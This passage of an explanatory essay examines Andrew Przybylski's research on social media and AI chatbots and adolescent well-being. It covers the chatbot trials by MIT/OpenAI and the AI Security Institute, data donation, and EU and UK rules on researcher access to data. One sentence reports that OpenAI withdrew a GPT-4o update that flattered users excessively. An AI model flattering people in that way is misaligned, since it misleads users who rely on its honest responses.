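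Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the data, and they have only extracts that the plaintiffs' lawyers chose. The catalogue as a whole has a similar problem, because leaks and lawsuits do not select studies neutrally and nobody outside Meta can say what the rest of the company's research found. Some of the evidence is also weaker than an experiment. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* cites research by Meta in which large majorities of clinicians believed that social media worsens anxiety and depression in adolescents, but clinicians mostly see adolescents who are unwell.

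Project Mercury strongly supports Przybylski's premise that companies withhold relevant evidence from independent scientists. It also suggests that the withheld data may not be reassuring.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Haidt and Rausch think governments already know enough to act. In *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough* (2026), they separate the question of whether social media caused the rise in teenage depression after 2010 from the question of whether it is a reasonably safe product for children today. They think academics may argue about the first for decades, but parents and legislators need an answer to the second now. Some of the harms they list, such as bullying and sexual blackmail, happen to identifiable children, so nobody has to infer them from a correlation between hours of use and mood.

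Their case is less secure for depression and anxiety. They cite experiments in which people who cut down on social media improved by about 0.22 standard deviations on average, and note that childhood maltreatment has an effect of about the same size on the risk of depression. But a modest improvement in how people say they feel after cutting down is a very different outcome from a lasting risk of illness.

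Przybylski gave his warning about untested restrictions before the Mercury documents became public, while Parliament was debating Britain's Online Safety Bill. He said the bill had "no scientific foundation" and complained that "silver bullet fantasies" were taking the place of reliable ways to direct help where it is needed. He is concerned that nobody has measured what young people lose because of such limits. A ban might protect some teenagers from blackmail but cut others off from their only friends.

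The disagreement is easier to see as a simple inequality. A restriction is worth adopting if

p × B > C

where p is the probability that the product does the suspected harm, B is the benefit of the restriction if it does, and C is the cost to everyone it affects. Haidt and Rausch argue that p and B are high. Przybylski replies, in effect, that p is uncertain and that C is not zero.

Haidt and Rausch are right that governments should not wait for certainty. If governments act only on evidence that companies control, companies have a good reason to withhold it. But Haidt and Rausch's evidence supports some restrictions much better than others. Cases of sexual blackmail are enough to justify limits on strangers contacting children, whatever the link between screen time and mood. A ban on accounts for everyone under 16 needs more evidence, because it also affects children who were not being harmed.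 A week-long pilot among Facebook users cannot show that those children would be better off.

Przybylski's demand for data matters as much after a ban on accounts for under-sixteens as before it. Without company records, a government would struggle to find out how many under-sixteens had kept their accounts by lying about their age. It would be even harder to find out whether those who left were happier.

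## AI chatbots: what data exist and who can get them

Przybylski and his Oxford colleagues expect AI to provoke the same dispute as social media unless researchers change how they work. In their 2025 paper in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*, Mansfield and colleagues warn that in ten years people could be "caught up in the next media panic", as earlier generations were in panics over radio dramas, comics and Dungeons & Dragons. A 2023 report by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found that two in five British children aged 7 to 12 and four in five teenagers aged 13 to 17 already used generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images).

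Przybylski and his co-authors think it is too early to tell which forms of AI will help and which will harm. In a statement quoted in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers advocate for comprehensive framework to study AI's impact*, Przybylski called for research that would "hold big tech firms accountable" and said that people have to act now if AI is to be safe for children.

Above all, they want researchers to ask precise causal questions. "Does AI harm teenagers?" is too vague to test. A testable version would name the people, the product, the alternative and the outcome. For example, if a companion chatbot limited each conversation to 30 minutes, how would the loneliness of its 15-year-old users change over three months?

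Mansfield and colleagues recommend that researchers draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect before choosing an analysis. The diagram helps researchers decide which background factors to adjust for, which is the question in the dispute with Twenge and Haidt over parents' distress. In the chatbot example, researchers should adjust for how lonely the teenagers were at the start, but not for time with friends, because the chatbot may reduce it.

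Mansfield and colleagues' sample question, how to ensure that children "adapt optimally to technological innovation", falls short of this standard. It specifies no product, comparison or outcome, and it assumes that children should adapt to the product rather than the other way round.

They think that asking teenagers to estimate their hours of AI use would be an even worse measure than asking about social media, because companies are building AI into the apps that children use at home and at school. They want records of which AI systems a child encountered and how. Researchers would first interview adolescents and the engineers who build the systems to find out what is worth recording.

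Users could give researchers some of those records through data donation, since the law in Britain, California and Japan entitles people to a copy of their own data. Mansfield and colleagues also suggest building imitation platforms for experiments and placing independent researchers inside companies.

Their other proposals would help researchers combine results. A shared repository would hold measures of AI exposure, well-being and background factors such as family income, so that different teams could measure the same things. "Living" reviews, which their authors update as new studies appear, would rate the quality of the evidence. Of the twelve systematic reviews on social media and young people's mental health that Mansfield and colleagues examined, eleven rated the quality of the studies, but only four used the ratings in their main findings.

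### What the first chatbot studies could measure

In the Huo Family Foundation's interview *In Conversation With…Andrew Przybylski* (2025), Przybylski said that researchers who want to establish causes will need intervention studies, in which they change something and observe what happens. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported a large study of this kind, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined a way of talking to the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal subjects, impersonal subjects or any subject).

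By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the participants chose how long to talk, and a bad month might make someone both talk to a chatbot more and feel lonelier. The study's design therefore doesn't support the claim, made in one of the paper's headings, that daily use "impacts loneliness".

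The comparison between voice and text has better support, because the researchers assigned it at random. With time spent held constant, people in both voice groups were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed, though the differences were small and faded with heavier use. But holding time constant weakens the comparison, as a causal diagram would have shown. People given the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for people who typed, so the voice probably led them to talk longer. If longer conversations do harm, adjusting for their length removes some of the harm that the voice caused. The adjustment also compares people who talked for a long time with a plain text chatbot to people who needed an engaging voice to talk as long, and those may be different kinds of people.

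Average use was also only 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a chatbot.

OpenAI could look for such people in its own records. For the companion study, described in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the company ran automated classifiers over nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions to look for signs of empathy, affection or support, and combined the results with user surveys. The vast majority of conversations contained no such signs. Emotional conversations made up a large share of use only among a small group of heavy voice users, who were also more likely to call ChatGPT a friend.

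OpenAI points out that averages across the whole platform could miss effects on such a small group. If one user in a thousand became one standard deviation lonelier, the average would move by 0.001 standard deviations, which no ordinary survey could detect. Yet on a service with 100 million users, 100,000 people would be affected. Researchers would need company records just to find enough of them to study.

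Nobody read the conversations, and the process kept only the classifiers' labels. This protected users but makes the labels hard to check. As a hypothetical example, if 1% of conversations were emotional, and a classifier caught 90% of those but also wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, only about 15% of the flagged conversations would be emotional. Because such errors are possible, independent researchers would want to compare a sample of labels with the text.

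Researchers can get the text of chats from users who donate it. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Of these, 244 also donated their chats, totalling 4,363 sessions and 413,509 messages. People who used the chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively, disclosed a lot about themselves and had little support from other people.

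With the donated chats, the researchers could check what people said they used the service for against what they wrote there, which they could not have done with only a log of minutes spent. But 78% of those surveyed did not donate, and people may be least willing to share the conversations that matter most. The study also could not show whether companionship with a chatbot made people unhappy or unhappy people sought it out. With Character.AI's records, researchers could have compared donors' use with everyone else's and followed new users from their first conversation.

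The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the effects of chatbot advice rather than companionship. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025), Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to conversations with GPT-4o, the model used in the MIT trial. Some discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships for 20 minutes, while a comparison group talked about hobbies and interests. Of those who got advice, 75% later reported following it. Two to three weeks after the conversations, their well-being was no better than the comparison group's.

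Unlike the MIT trial, this trial had a comparison for advice, though everyone in both trials talked to a chatbot. A single conversation set up by researchers may differ from months of asking the same chatbot about a failing marriage. OpenAI's records could show how often people do that, but not whether they followed the advice, unless they came back and mentioned it. Company data are therefore less complete for chatbots than for games, where the company's server records the play itself. Researchers would still need surveys, or records from employers and doctors, to see what happened after a chatbot gave advice, such as whether someone left a job.

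The participants in all four studies were adults, as in the studies of game players. Mansfield and colleagues note that collaborations with companies tend to leave out under-age users because of privacy concerns.

### Private text and changing models

Without names, a list of gaming sessions reveals fairly little about the players. Removing the name from a chat offers much less protection, because the user may have typed in a diagnosis, an employer or details of a friend's affair, and the friend has not consented to any use of the chat. The Open Play team published its gaming records for anyone to download, but researchers could not responsibly do the same with thousands of such chats.

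Przybylski's demands for company data and for open data therefore conflict here. As a compromise, researchers could publish their code, plans and summary figures, and let other approved researchers check the chats on a secure computer. Alternatively, outsiders could write a classifier, test it on donated chats and have the company run it on the rest. Outsiders would then choose what to measure, though the public would still have to trust the company to run the classifier properly.

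Chatbots also change while people are studying them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them excessively. A four-week study that spanned the update would have combined the effects of two rather different versions of GPT-4o. Games get updates too, but a chatbot update can change how the chatbot responds to someone who says they feel worthless, and a new level in a racing game is unlikely to do anything comparable.

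A useful chatbot log would therefore record the conversation, the model version, the company's hidden instructions to the model and any experiment the user was part of. Users who donate their chats can generally supply only the conversation.

Researchers often cannot get even basic records. The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, launched a programme to support research on how AI affects people's thinking, emotions and relationships. Almost every researcher it consulted had had trouble getting data.

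### Compulsory access in Europe and Britain

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give non-public data to vetted researchers, meaning those whom a regulator has approved to request it. The EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The resulting duties take effect around the turn of the year, so in early December researchers could not yet request ChatGPT data under the Act.

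The procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure.
2. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides whether the request is justified. OpenAI's European base is in Ireland.
3. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets.
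4. The researchers receive the data under agreed safeguards and must publish their results free of charge.

The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU or what companies do to reduce them. These risks include serious harm to mental well-being and threats to the protection of minors, so Przybylski's questions would easily meet this requirement.

It is less clear whether researchers could obtain private conversations, which the Act neither lists as available nor rules out. Researchers would have to show that they needed the text and that their request was proportionate, and data protection law would still apply. A regulator would probably approve counts of conversations by topic, or labels from a classifier, more readily than transcripts. OpenAI might also argue that a chat about loneliness in which ChatGPT never searches the web is not part of a search engine.

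Social media companies' record suggests that a legal right will not be enough. The Act also entitles researchers to data that are already public, such as posts and view counts, which should be much easier to share. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to these data too burdensome, often leaving researchers with partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. If companies resist sharing public posts, researchers can expect more resistance to sharing private chats.

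Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers. The Act gives researchers no access to data until ministers make those regulations.

Such regulations might also miss many chatbots, because the power to make them covers services regulated under the Online Safety Act of 2023, which Parliament wrote mainly for social media and search engines. Ofcom said in November 2024 that the 2023 Act applied to chatbots that search several websites and to services where users share chatbots they have made. That would include Character.AI and ChatGPT's web search. A chatbot that only held private conversations could fall outside the Act, although emotional dependence would be most likely to develop in those conversations.

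### Przybylski's work with technology companies

Until compulsory access works, researchers need companies' goodwill. Przybylski has closer links with the industry than most of its critics would like. The Huo Family Foundation, which has given his research programme about £1.3 million since 2019, says he deals daily with leaders in the social media, games and AI industries.

When OpenAI set up its well-being council in October 2025, Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* listed Przybylski among its eight members. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on Adolescent Well-Being in the Digital Age* still described him as a member in January 2026. By June, OpenAI's own announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), listed six members, not including him. By August, his institute profile mentioned only that he had provided advice in 2025. Neither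 OpenAI nor the institute gives a reason for the change.

The council reportedly clashed with OpenAI in January 2026 over a planned "Adult Mode" for ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report, the council's members unanimously opposed the plan. They argued that AI-generated erotica could encourage unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would get around the age checks. It is not clear whether Przybylski was still a member then, so the objection can't be attributed to him.

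In the Lancet paper, Przybylski also declared funding as a consultant to the Sync Digital Wellbeing Program, which he advised from 2022 to 2024, and his contribution to the Center for Open Science's project with Meta. He and Vuorre said that the Center had asked for their help, Meta had no power of approval over it, and nobody had promised them anything in return. The Lancet paper calls for clear rules on disclosing conflicts of interest, whether they favour the industry or its opponents.

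Critics have also questioned the independence of his research. *Why Three Studies by Vuorre and Przybylski Should Not Be Used*, a commentary in *Clinical Psychological Science*, lists Meta's involvement in the research design of one study among its objections. If that is the study of 72 countries, the objection conflicts with Technology Networks' report that Facebook did not influence the study's design. Replying to an essay about the same three papers, Przybylski and Vuorre wrote that its arguments lacked "elements of genuine scientific inquiry".

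Przybylski gives any industry fees to charity, which removes the most obvious motive for pleasing a company. But a researcher whose next study depends on Nintendo or Meta still has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Preregistration and open code can expose an analysis changed to suit a company, but not the studies that the company declined to support. The EU's rules address that problem more directly. Przybylski would have to convince a regulator that he was independent of commercial interests, and the company could not choose whether he or one of his critics received the data.
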